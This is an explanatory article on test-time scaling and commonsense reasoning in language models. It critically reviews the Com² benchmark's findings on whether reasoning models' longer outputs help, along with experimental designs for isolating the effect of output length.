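# Do more output tokens at inference improve commonsense reasoning?

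## What are test-time scaling and commonsense reasoning?

Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a language model answers a question, usually by generating more text, to improve the answer. It works in mathematics and programming, where models that write out their reasoning before answering solve problems they get wrong when they answer immediately. Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that the question leaves unstated. For example, it takes commonsense reasoning to conclude that a tin can makes a poor pillow, or that a man who left a room did not see what happened there afterwards. Extra text might help with commonsense reasoning too, and there are decent arguments on both sides.

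### Output tokens and how models spend them

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from the question and everything it has generated so far. The output tokens are all the tokens the model generates in response to a question, including any reasoning hidden from the user. Each one requires another pass through the network, so their number is a rough measure of the computation used to produce an answer.

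A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out step by step before its final answer. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Its example question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model answered directly, it gave 27. When the prompt included a worked solution to a similar problem, the model first wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

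Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt. A reasoning model produces a long chain without that prompting because its developers trained it to in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. They use worked examples, reinforcement learning (the model makes attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely) or both. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe worked examples followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant method. The resulting chains are messier than the one for the apple sum. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* that they contain checks, abandoned attempts and fresh starts, often marked by "wait" or "alternatively".

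Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns their trained reasoning on or off. A reasoning budget is a limit or effort level that governs how many reasoning tokens a model may use. The number it actually uses can be very different, because a model may stop far short of its limit, and models do not reliably keep to a token count requested in the prompt.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) enforced token budgets by intervening while the model generated its reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer with the reasoning it had so far. To lengthen it, they suppressed that marker and inserted the word "Wait". In one case the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop; after the "Wait" it recounted and found three. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, longer reasoning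 raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. Accuracy then stopped improving, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Instead of generating one longer chain, a user can sample several answers to the same question and keep the most common one, a method called majority voting. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for chains of thought in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that wrong chains make different mistakes and so reach different answers, while correct chains agree. They sampled 40 chains per question, which used roughly forty times as many tokens as one chain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, a gain of 17.9 percentage points. Voting still selects a wrong answer if most chains make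 the same mistake.

Muennighoff and colleagues expected one long chain of reasoning to beat many separate ones, since later steps can build on earlier results. Their reasoning model did outperform their starting model, even when they took a vote over as many as 64 of the starting model's answers. But the reasoning model had also been trained on 1,000 worked solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chain length.

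### Why length pays in mathematics

One reason is that the number of layers in a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, limits how many operations can depend on one another in a single pass. The number of layers is fixed, and each layer works on the output of the one below. A token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a chain of T steps allows about T dependent operations.

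*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that chain of thought can expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those a logic circuit can solve when its depth does not grow with the input. With T steps of chain of thought, and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. This result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The paper's experiments fit the theory. Addition with wrap-around, which is easy to compute in parallel, needed no chain even in very shallow networks. Three tasks that researchers believe to be inherently serial, such as composing a long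 series of permutations, needed either a chain or a very deep network, and in some cases depth alone was not enough.

What a chain carries from step to step is easy to see in long multiplication. Take 8493 × 7, working from the right:

- 3 × 7 = 21. Write 1, carry 2.
- 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. Write 5, carry 6.
- 4 × 7 + 6 = 34. Write 4, carry 3.
- 8 × 7 + 3 = 59. Write 59.

The product is 59451. Every line after the first needs the carry from the line above.

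Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model on such problems. The model was nearly perfect when it wrote out a chain of thought, but without one it struggled from three-digit by three-digit problems upwards and failed completely on larger numbers. They then changed the first carry from 2 to 4 in the chain for this same sum, and the model continued with 59471, which is correct given the altered carry. In causal theory, this is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside to see what follows. It shows that the model was using the written carry. There were exceptions, such as when multiplying by 1, where the model tended to copy the number and ignore the changed digit.

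The content of the tokens matters more than their number. Zhu and colleagues deleted the words from the chain of thought, leaving only numbers and symbols, and lost almost no accuracy. Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots as long as the required equation before answering, which did about as well as no chain. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better, which is evidence against the idea that the chain helps only by activating relevant knowledge, at least for word problems.

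Longer outputs also help in mathematics because of how models are trained. A program can compare 59451 with the known answer. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, the program scores each final answer without grading the steps, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that beat the group's average. Such checks sometimes pass flawed work. Xia and colleagues cite mathematical solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and code that passes its tests but fails further ones. Still, the scores are easy to compute and mostly reliable, and training on them can produce long chains of reasoning in which the model corrects itself.

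Test-time scaling can also cause overthinking, where a model reasons for longer than is useful. This wastes tokens or turns a right answer into a wrong one. Xia and colleagues mention models that generate hundreds of tokens to answer 2 + 3.

### What a commonsense question looks like

Commonsense conclusions are seldom certain. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects the definitions in use, including one from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus based on plausibility, in which conclusions are reasonable given the facts at hand but not guaranteed to be correct. In their example, a six-foot person is holding a two-foot person in his arms, and anyone told that the two are father and son will assume the taller one is the father.

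To get scores out of such material, researchers mostly use multiple-choice questions, and much of their effort goes into wrong options that look right.

To build *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) gave paid workers a word such as "river" and three things found at rivers, and had them write a question for each thing that ruled out the other two. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical know-how with practical goals, each paired with a working solution and a subtly broken one. In about 60% of cases, the two solutions differ by a word or two. In *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), the task is to work out whom or what a pronoun refers to, and changing one word flips the answer. For *HellaSwag*, where the task is to choose how a story continues, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had a language model write wrong endings and kept the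 ones that fooled another model.

Tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs are based on a psychological experiment with children, in which one character moves an object while another is away. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras et al., 2022) used ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories that follow the same pattern. COPA, an older test of reasoning about cause and effect, presents an event with two possible causes or results. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin et al., 2019) took a similar approach to social situations, with 38,000 questions about people's motives and reactions.

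The first five items below paraphrase real ones. The sixth is an invented item in COPA's format.

| Kind | Test | Item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | CommonsenseQA | Where on a river could you fill a cup by holding it upright, on a dry day? Waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble or mountain? | Waterfall |
| Physical know-how | PIQA | For an outdoor pillow, should you blow into a tin can or a trash bag before tying it with a rubber band? | Trash bag |
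| Pronoun resolution | WinoGrande | Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he had less time before school. Who is "he"? | Robert (with "more", Samuel) |
| Story continuation | HellaSwag | A woman chases a dog around outside, trying to bathe it. Which of four endings comes next? | She gets it wet and it runs off again |
| Other people's beliefs | ToMi | The banana is in the basket. Nathan leaves, and Noah moves it to the suitcase. Where will Nathan look? | Basket |
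| Effects of events | COPA | Someone unplugged the shop's freezer overnight. What was the result: the ice cream melted, or the ice cream sold out? | It melted |

A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened if a past event had been different, such as whether the ice cream would have lasted if someone had plugged the freezer back in at midnight.

People score between 89% and 96% on the first four tests, so the questions are easy for their intended audience. But the tests have flaws that these scores don't show. Do and colleagues estimate that about 27% of CommonsenseQA items depend on knowledge other than common sense, such as encyclopedic facts. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found HellaSwag items with typos, misleading prompts and options that are equally correct. When two options are equally correct, more reasoning can't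 reliably identify the intended one. Some items can also be answered from the options alone. On SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, Zellers and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 Google model, on the four endings without the story. It chose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% with the story and 25% by chance.

### Two expectations about length

Everyday questions may involve several unstated steps, in which case writing them down should help for the same reason that writing down a carry helps in arithmetic. Talmor and colleagues marked the separate skills a person would need for each of 100 CommonsenseQA questions, such as knowing where things are found or what causes what, and found an average of 1.75 per question. Wei and colleagues give a clearer example from StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions with unstated steps. The written chain for "Would a pear sink in water?" gives the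 density of a pear, compares it with that of water and concludes that the pear would float. The belief stories also require keeping track of events, since the answer depends on who was present at each move. In 2022 GPT-3, without a written chain, correctly answered 90–100% of ToMi's questions about where the object was, but at most about 60% of those about where someone would look for it. Guessing between the two options would get 50%, so GPT-3 could track the object but had trouble with the extra inference.

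The rival expectation is that more tokens should help little, because most everyday questions require only recalling the right fact and seeing that it applies. An average of 1.75 skills is not many, and a network with dozens of layers may well make two inferences in a single pass. Some of Wei and colleagues' results fit this expectation. Chains of thought helped little on CommonsenseQA, and on one-step arithmetic problems they helped little or hurt performance. A model may also have the fact but fail to use it. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 trick questions, attributes models' errors to surface cues rather than missing knowledge. Such a cue, or shortcut, usually points to the right answer but here points to a wrong one. If a chain starts from a shortcut, more tokens may only elaborate the error, though they also give the model more chances to catch it.

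In Wang and colleagues' 2022 results, voting raised PaLM-540B's score by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 6.3 on StrategyQA, compared with 17.9 on GSM8K. Because the starting scores differed, the share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. It was about 8% on CommonsenseQA, 26% on StrategyQA and 41% on GSM8K, which is the order we would expect if gains depended on the number of steps. But the pattern disappears with an older, weaker GPT-3 model. Voting added 8.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 8.8 on GSM8K, and it removed a larger share of the errors on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K. A weak model makes random mistakes on any subject, and voting averages them out. A gain from extra tokens is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a question had hidden steps.

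## What did the Com² benchmark find about output length?

CommonsenseQA questions require fewer than two skills on average, so a long chain of thought has little to add. Everyday questions with more unstated steps would be a fairer test. In *Com²*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) built such questions around chains of four causal links. They tested sixteen models and concluded that writing more tokens does not always help with commonsense reasoning. Their scores support this on the larger of the benchmark's two sets. On the smaller, harder set, most of the reasoning models scored higher, but their lead comes mostly or entirely from one task with an unusual scoring rule.

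### From causal chains to questions

A causal event graph is a diagram whose nodes are events described in ordinary language and whose arrows run from causes to effects, with no loops. Xiong and colleagues took sample events from an existing graph and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, propose more and then extend each event into a chain of five. The prompt for the basic chains required a long enough time gap that nobody could infer the last event from the first alone. Most questions give the first event and ask for a long-term outcome, so answering them requires working out the events in between.

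There are five tasks with 500 questions each, and each task alters the chain in a different way. The examples below come from the paper's diagram of the method.

| Task | What the question asks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The long-term outcome of an event | Human activity raises carbon emissions, and so on | Flooding |
| Decision | Which measures would prevent a bad outcome | Human activity leads to flooding on one chain and to inequality, by way of super AI, on another | Several, including new energy |
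| Transition | The long-term outcome, where one wrong option comes from a chain that doesn't hold together | Swimming in the sea leaves people refreshed, but also makes them swallow salt water | Better sleep (not dehydration) |
| Intervention | The long-term outcome after an added event | Pressure can end in success or in breakdown | Breakdown |
| Counterfactual | What would have followed if a past event had been different | The Normandy landings never happen | A longer war |

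In the Transition example, drinking salt water causes dehydration, and swimmers swallow some salt water, but too little to become dehydrated. The causal chain therefore fails, even though each link is true in some situation.

Four of the tasks have one right option. The Decision task has several, and a model's score is the fraction of them it selects, or 0 if it also selects a wrong option. For example, if three of five options are right, a model that selects two of them scores 0.67, and one that selects all three plus a wrong option scores 0.

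The paper's opening example is structured like an Intervention question: what long-term effect will playing basketball have on someone with a calcium deficiency?

1. The starting event is playing basketball.
2. On the common chain, playing improves physical health, which leads to stronger bones.
3. The added event is the calcium deficiency, which interrupts that chain.
4. On the less common chain, exercising with the deficiency causes injuries, which lead to a weakened body.

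The right answer is "a weakened body". Among the wrong options, "stronger bones" is the tempting one because exercise usually does strengthen bones. A chain of thought could help a model reject that option by spelling out what the deficiency does to a player's bones, but it could also list the benefits of exercise at greater length and reach the same wrong answer. The item also has a weakness, since the intended answer depends on how severe the deficiency is and the question omits this. Someone with a mild deficiency who plays once a week may well end up with stronger bones.

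Xiong and colleagues built the hard set from a published collection of more than 400 detective stories. GPT-4o-mini extracted the criminal from each story and summarized the facts and everyone's actions as a list of clues. The resulting set has 418 questions in each of three tasks, 1,254 in total. A Decision question asks what would have prevented the crime. A Counterfactual question changes something in the story and asks for the outcome. For Intervention, they removed the key clue from the list, put it into the question as the "intervention", and asked who committed the crime. A new clue changes what the detective knows but not the crime itself, so this is not an intervention in the sense of causal theory. The task therefore has little in common with the benchmark's other Intervention task besides the name.

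Human annotators averaged 92% on the main set and 90% on the hard set, but they could see the causal graphs, which contain the intended answers. Their scores show that the answers mostly follow from the graphs, but not how well people would do with only the question, which is all the models had.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Four of the reasoning models can be compared with the known models they were built from. Marco-o1 comes from Qwen2-7B, and QwQ-32B-Preview (QwQ below) from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-O1 and R1-distilled both come from LLaMA-3.1-8B, and R1-distilled was trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All sixteen models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are out of date.

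Every model, including the ordinary ones, was prompted to write a chain of thought before answering. The comparison is therefore between a model's usual chain of thought and the longer one that its post-trained version learned to write. It doesn't include a condition in which models answered without reasoning.

Each table cell gives the starting model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's. Xiong and colleagues report the averages in the first two columns, and the last column was recalculated from their task scores.

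| Pair | Main set | Hard set | Hard set without Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Marco-o1 | 58.1, 52.1 | 54.7, 62.8 | 68.0, 62.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Open-O1 | 58.0, 50.3 | 53.6, 61.8 | 61.5, 61.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, R1-distilled | 58.0, 54.7 | 53.6, 62.7 | 61.5, 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ | 60.7, 56.7 | 54.8, 52.0 | 67.0, 57.1 |

On the main set, all four reasoning models scored 3 to 8 points lower than the models they came from. Across twenty comparisons (four pairs of models on five tasks), the reasoning model scored lower in nineteen and tied in one. Marco-o1 and Open-O1 lost the most on Decision (17.5 and 16.4 points), but they still scored about 3 and 5.5 points lower with Decision excluded.

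Xiong and colleagues suggest that overthinking may be the cause. That is possible, but accuracy scores can't confirm it. Someone would have to read the reasoning chains to see whether the models reached the right answer and then changed it.

The training data is another possible explanation. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1, the Open-O1 project fine-tuned models on a dataset of long chains of thought whose origin is unclear. *Marco-o1* (2024), the report that introduced that model, lists 60,266 training examples, of which 45,125 come from a filtered version of the Open-O1 dataset. Training on this data could lower a model's accuracy on everyday questions regardless of output length, and comparing two different models can't separate that effect from the effect of length. Because they share training data, the Marco-o1 and Open-O1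 rows are also not independent evidence.

### The hard set without Decision

On the hard set, the order reverses for three of the four pairs, with the reasoning models ahead by 8 to 9 points. Xiong and colleagues write that reasoning models do better there, although QwQ is an exception in their table. They add that the improvement is mainly in Decision, the hardest of the three tasks, and take this as further proof that reasoning models have a greater advantage on harder tasks.

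The last column of the table shows how much depends on that one task. When only Intervention and Counterfactual count, Marco-o1 falls 5 points behind Qwen2-7B, and Open-O1 ties with LLaMA-3.1-8B. QwQ's deficit grows from 3 points to 10. Only R1-distilled keeps a lead, of 2.4 points, which is about one standard error for a difference between two models on 836 questions. (In a heat map elsewhere in the paper, Marco-o1's scores on these two tasks are a point or two lower and identical to Open-O1's, probably through a copying error. Using them would put Marco-o1 slightly further behind.)

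The two reasoning models derived from LLaMA-3.1-8B showed no advantage over it on main-set Intervention, a task about as hard as hard-set Decision. They scored 30.4% and 30.0% on Intervention, where LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 30.4%, below its 37.6% on Decision. Decision's difficulty alone is therefore not enough reason to expect an advantage on that task.

The main set also has its own Decision task, with the same scoring rule, and the reasoning models did worse on it.

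| Change from starting model | Decision, main set | Decision, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | −17.5 | +34.5 |
| Open-O1 | −16.4 | +24.9 |
| R1-distilled | −1.5 | +22.6 |
| QwQ | −5.3 | +11.6 |

Better reasoning about how to prevent things should raise scores in both columns at least a little. The swing looks more like a change in how the models answer multi-select questions. Marco-o1 and Open-O1 scored within 0.2 points of each other on both Decision tasks, even though their starting models were 9.5 points apart on the harder one. We would expect this if both had picked up the same answering habit from their shared training data. For example, a habit of selecting many options would raise scores where most options are right and sharply lower them where few are. This is a guess, and counting the options each model selected would test it. Xiong and colleagues offer a similar explanation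 for another result. When models they had trained on their own examples improved on hard-set Decision, they suggested that the models had previously been unable to handle multi-select questions well.

It isn't clear that the hard set is harder than the main set. Most models average lower on the hard set, but only the main set includes the Direct task, on which nearly all models score 75% or more. On the three tasks that both sets share, Qwen2-7B averages 54.3% on the main set and 54.7% on the hard set, and LLaMA-3.1-8B averages 53.3% and 53.6%. The Intervention task is much easier in the detective stories. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models memorized the stories during their initial training, which would make it easy to name the criminal.

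So only one task supports the claim that reasoning models have a greater advantage on harder commonsense questions, and the gain on that task is more likely due to its scoring rule than its difficulty. The claim may still be true of other questions.

### Intervention scores near 30%

On the main set's Intervention task, all sixteen models scored between 24% and 34%, while guessing among four or five options would get 20–25%. GPT-4o, the strongest general model overall, got 32%. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the questions, got 31%, and the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B got 24%. On Counterfactual, the same three models scored 69%, 71% and 47%, so ability clearly matters on other tasks.

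Xiong and colleagues conclude that models have limited "reasoning breadth" and struggle when a sudden event turns a situation in an unusual direction. If so, models that answer wrongly should mostly choose the common outcome, like "stronger bones" in the basketball example, but an accuracy score doesn't distinguish that error from any other.

Some of the benchmark's answers may also be wrong. GPT-4o-mini had to write a second chain less probable than the first, and the event added to the question is supposed to make the second chain's outcome more likely. When the added event is too weak to do that, the common outcome is still the better answer, but the benchmark marks it wrong. A model with good common sense would lose points on these questions however long it reasoned.

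Some questions may have a right option and a wrong option that mean the same thing. According to the main text, the right option is the last event of one chain, and a wrong option is the last event of the other. But in the appendix's prompt, Xiong and colleagues instruct GPT-4o-mini to end both chains in the same event. The model may often not have followed that instruction, and in the diagram's example the two chains do end differently, one in success and the other in breakdown. The data are public, so counting the items with matching endings would show how serious the problem is.

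Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) later used Com² in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* as one of seven tests for models they had trained on other causal data. After a quality inspection, they kept only the Counterfactual and Decision questions (991 items) because they judged these easier to verify. They also scored answers by F1, which combines the share of selected answers that are right with the share of right answers that the model selected, so one wrong selection no longer wipes out the credit for the others. Newer open models did fairly well on this version, with Qwen3-4B scoring 72.9 and Qwen3-32B scoring 79.8. However, Dai and colleagues ran these models with thinking mode off, so the results don't show how output length affects performance, and the F1 scores are not comparable with the original accuracies.

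These doubts weaken the main-set result less than the hard-set one. If we count only the original scores on the two tasks that Dai and colleagues kept, the reasoning models still score lower than their starting models in all eight comparisons. If we instead drop Decision and Intervention, they score 3.5 to 7.4 points lower.

### Token counts and accuracy

Xiong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of output tokens for three models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Open-O1, and a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B that they trained themselves. Each point stands for one model on one task. The token axis runs from about 200 to 500 on the main set and about 400 to 800 on the hard set.

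Com² mainly concludes that more tokens do not always improve performance. It says the test-time scaling seen in mathematics and code may not work for commonsense reasoning, because models can still fall for shortcuts. It adds that post-training can raise accuracy while reducing token use. The plot supports the main conclusion, since it shows that a model that writes more can be less accurate. The plot doesn't establish the shortcut explanation, because it doesn't show which wrong answers the models chose.

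Com² also cites the Intervention scores as support, because reasoning models did much worse there than the paper's own trained models. On the main set, Open-O1 got 30.4% and the trained LLaMA got 55.6%. But untrained LLaMA-3.1-8B also got 30.4%, so Open-O1's longer reasoning made no difference in either direction. The 25-point gap reflects what the trained model learned from 2,757 practice questions of the same type. The gap is evidence that this training works on this task, but it has little bearing on output length.

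Their last conclusion is more tentative. Token use on Com² was still far below what is usual in mathematics, and they look forward to seeing what test-time scaling can do for commonsense reasoning. The low token use limits their first conclusion quite a lot. A few hundred tokens is a short output for a reasoning model, and the plot leaves out R1-distilled, QwQ and o1-mini. With three models, each task has just three points, and the models differ in training as well as in output length. The experiment also didn't test how a single model's accuracy changes with a larger token budget.

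### Training on synthetic examples

Xiong and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on about 8,400 examples to see whether models could learn this kind of reasoning. They made the examples with the same process as the main set, and half were Direct questions. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after training.

| Task | Training examples | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4,184 | 83.2, 95.2 | 80.2, 93.4 |
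| Decision | 476 | 58.0, 76.3 | 59.3, 72.9 |
| Transition | 475 | 47.0, 54.2 | 47.6, 54.6 |
| Intervention | 2,757 | 30.4, 55.6 | 34.0, 45.4 |
| Counterfactual | 476 | 71.4, 91.6 | 69.6, 89.0 |
| Decision (hard set) | None | 37.6, 43.6 | 28.1, 42.6 |
| Intervention (hard set) | None | 48.9, 54.9 | 57.8, 48.7 |
| Counterfactual (hard set) | None | 74.2, 77.0 | 78.2, 75.1 |

Post-training raises the average on the main set, where the reasoning models had lost ground, by about 17 points for LLaMA and 13 for Qwen2. According to Xiong and colleagues, it can also reduce token use, so a model evidently doesn't need to write more to do better on these questions. It is less clear what causes the improvement, because the training and test questions were produced by the same process. Some of it is probably better everyday causal reasoning, and some may be better guessing about which answer this type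 of question calls for. On Intervention questions, for example, a model could gain a good deal just by learning to prefer the less ordinary outcome.

Transition improved least, by 7 points in both models. Xiong and colleagues suppose that models need more examples to learn to notice when a chain has moved into a different situation or contains wrong quantities. The number of examples can't fully explain the small improvement, because Counterfactual had practically the same number and improved by about 20 points. Spotting these faults may be harder to learn from examples, or the Transition questions may be less consistent with one another.

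The hard set is the better test of what the models learned, because its questions come from detective stories that were not in the training data. Xiong and colleagues describe the improvement there as noticeable but much smaller. That is fair for LLaMA, which improved on all three tasks, by 5 points on average. But Qwen2's average rose by less than 1 point, entirely because of Decision, the task with multi-select questions. Qwen2's score fell by 9 points on Intervention and by 3 on Counterfactual.

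Decision also distorts the comparison with the reasoning models. On average across the hard set, each trained model scores below the reasoning model built from the same model, and Xiong and colleagues infer that more types of training data are needed. Without Decision, the trained LLaMA beats Open-O1 by 66.0% to 61.5%, and the trained Qwen2 is 1 point behind Marco-o1.

### Giving models a worked analysis

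Each Com² question comes with a written analysis, which Xiong and colleagues call slow thinking. The analysis includes breaking the problem into parts, working through them, checking the reasoning and identifying the relevant context. For the main set, the causal graph guided its content. In a final experiment, Xiong and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B these analyses with the questions, and both models improved significantly on both sets.

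Here the models read the extra reasoning, so the added tokens were input rather than output. The analyses also drew on causal graphs, which a model normally doesn't have. The graph behind a main-set question contains the intended answer, so an analysis that follows the graph will tend to lead to that answer. Human evaluation put the reliability of the analyses at 88%, and a model should do better with a mostly reliable guide to the answer in its prompt.

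Both models could follow a sound argument about everyday causes and effects to its conclusion, so when they failed unaided, it was probably because their own reasoning missed the decisive point. This agrees with the earlier finding that writing out an equation helps with arithmetic but writing a row of dots does not. Decision was again the exception, as scores there did not rise to a very high level even with the analysis supplied. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this was due to the multi-select format and to analyses that were too long for the models to pick out the key information.

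## How can one tell whether extra tokens cause better answers?

Comparisons between different models, like the Com² token plot, can't isolate the effect of output length. Ideally, one model would answer the same question twice, with only the number of output tokens changed. No experiment quite does this, because the length of a model's reasoning depends on how hard the question is and how the attempt is going. Researchers instead use six designs, each with its own weakness.

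| Design | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare different models | Which model is more accurate | Differences in size or training |
| Turn thinking mode on and off in one model | Whether the mode helps | The mode may change how the model reasons, not just how much |
| Raise the reasoning budget | Whether a larger allowance helps | At low limits, the model may simply run out of room |
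| Compare long and short answers to the same question | Whether length predicts correctness | Attempts that go badly may run longer |
| Force the model to continue | Whether reasoning past its usual stopping point helps | The inserted cue may itself change the answer |
| Cut the reasoning off early | Whether the missing reasoning mattered | The model may answer badly because of the interruption |

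Testing one model with thinking on and off is much better than comparing different models, because the weights stay the same and the model answers every question both ways. Users can rely on the results to decide whether to turn thinking on, but the results don't show whether the benefit comes from the length of the output.

The effect of raising a token budget depends on where the limits fall relative to the length the model would normally use. In *s1*, accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of that rise to limits that stopped the model before it would have finished. Models with no training on long chains of thought produced the same kind of curve when Wu cut them off earlier and earlier. Such a curve shows that stopping a model too soon hurts accuracy, but not that the model would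 benefit from reasoning for longer than it normally does.

### Hard questions draw longer answers

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a researcher sorts the answers by length.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
| All questions | 80 of 100 right (80%) | 59 of 100 right (59%) |

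Long answers are 5 points more accurate than short ones on easy questions and 10 points more accurate on hard ones, but 21 points less accurate overall because most long answers are to hard questions. Difficulty is a confounder: it affects both length and accuracy. At these rates, the model would get 145 questions right if it answered them all at length and 130 if it answered them all briefly. The extra tokens therefore help, even though length and accuracy are negatively correlated.

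### Long and short answers to the same question

Difficulty labels are rough, so comparing several answers to the same question is a better control. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with QwQ, LIMO, DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller models trained on R1's outputs. They sampled five solutions per question on three mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The longest of the five was about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate. For every model on every test, correct solutions were shorter on average than incorrect ones to the same questions.

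The finding doesn't show that length does harm, because attempts at the same question can also differ in difficulty. Imagine that a model tries one question 100 times:

- In 60 attempts it finds a good approach at once and finishes in 1,000 tokens, with 54 right.
- In the other 40 it starts badly. If it stopped at 1,000 tokens, only 4 would be right, but it continues to 3,000 and gets 20 right.

The correct solutions average about 1,540 tokens and the wrong ones about 2,540. But the extra tokens raised the number of correct solutions from 58 to 74.

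Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 answers per question from ten models and subtracted each question's average length and accuracy. Shorter answers were still more accurate for most models. This controls for the difficulty of the question, but an attempt that runs into trouble may still be both longer and more likely to fail. They therefore also took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that had ended in a wrong answer, deleted the last abandoned approach, and had the model continue from there. It reached the right answer 24% of the time, compared with 10% when the abandoned approach stayed in. This suggests that some extra tokens make answers worse. However, deleting any part of a failed solution gives the model another chance, and they would have needed to delete similar amounts of other text to see how much that alone helps.

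Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared long and short solutions that another model judged to follow the same plan. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but the effect of length fell to about zero in the matched pairs. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were half a point less accurate on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. This is good evidence that length is not harmful in itself. The comparison could miss a benefit, though, because a model may use extra tokens to replace a bad plan with a good one, and same-plan pairs exclude those cases.

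The effect also depends on the test questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. A test on which a model is nearly always right is therefore unlikely to show much effect.

### Forcing a model to continue

Inserting "Wait", as *s1* does, is an intervention because the researcher, not the model, decides that reasoning will continue. Zeng and colleagues prompted five models to continue 40 times on AIME competition problems. QwQ and the smallest R1-trained model got steadily worse. The other three improved at first and then fluctuated. The models corrected fewer than 10% of wrong answers, and two of them kept the original wrong answer at least 70% of the time.

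Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found a similar rise and fall and called the early gains a mirage. As in *s1*, they repeatedly inserted "Wait" into the reasoning of three models trained on R1's outputs. The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 reasoning tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with about 16,000.

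Their explanation is that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied without making its reasoning better. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with spread σ, whose center is a distance d from the best answer. The score is another bell curve, of width τ, centered on the best answer. The expected score is then:

exp(−d² / (2(σ² + τ²))) / √(2π(σ² + τ²))

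With τ = 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Spread of answers (σ) | Center 3 away from the best answer | Center on the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2.83 | 0.081 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

When the center of the answers is far from the target, a wider spread puts more answers near the target, so the score rises. If the spread keeps growing, most answers land too far away on either side and the score falls. The score peaks at σ² = d² − τ², which is 8 in this example. Since d, the distance from the center to the target, never changes, the early gain doesn't come from better reasoning. When the center is already on the target, any extra spread lowers the score.

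As evidence, Ghosal and colleagues report that entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 on GSM8K as average length grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. An entropy of 2.79 looks too high for a model that still gets at least 70% of its answers right. Even if the unit is bits, the model would have to give about 80 equally common wrong answers per question. The calculation may treat different wordings of the same answer as different answers.

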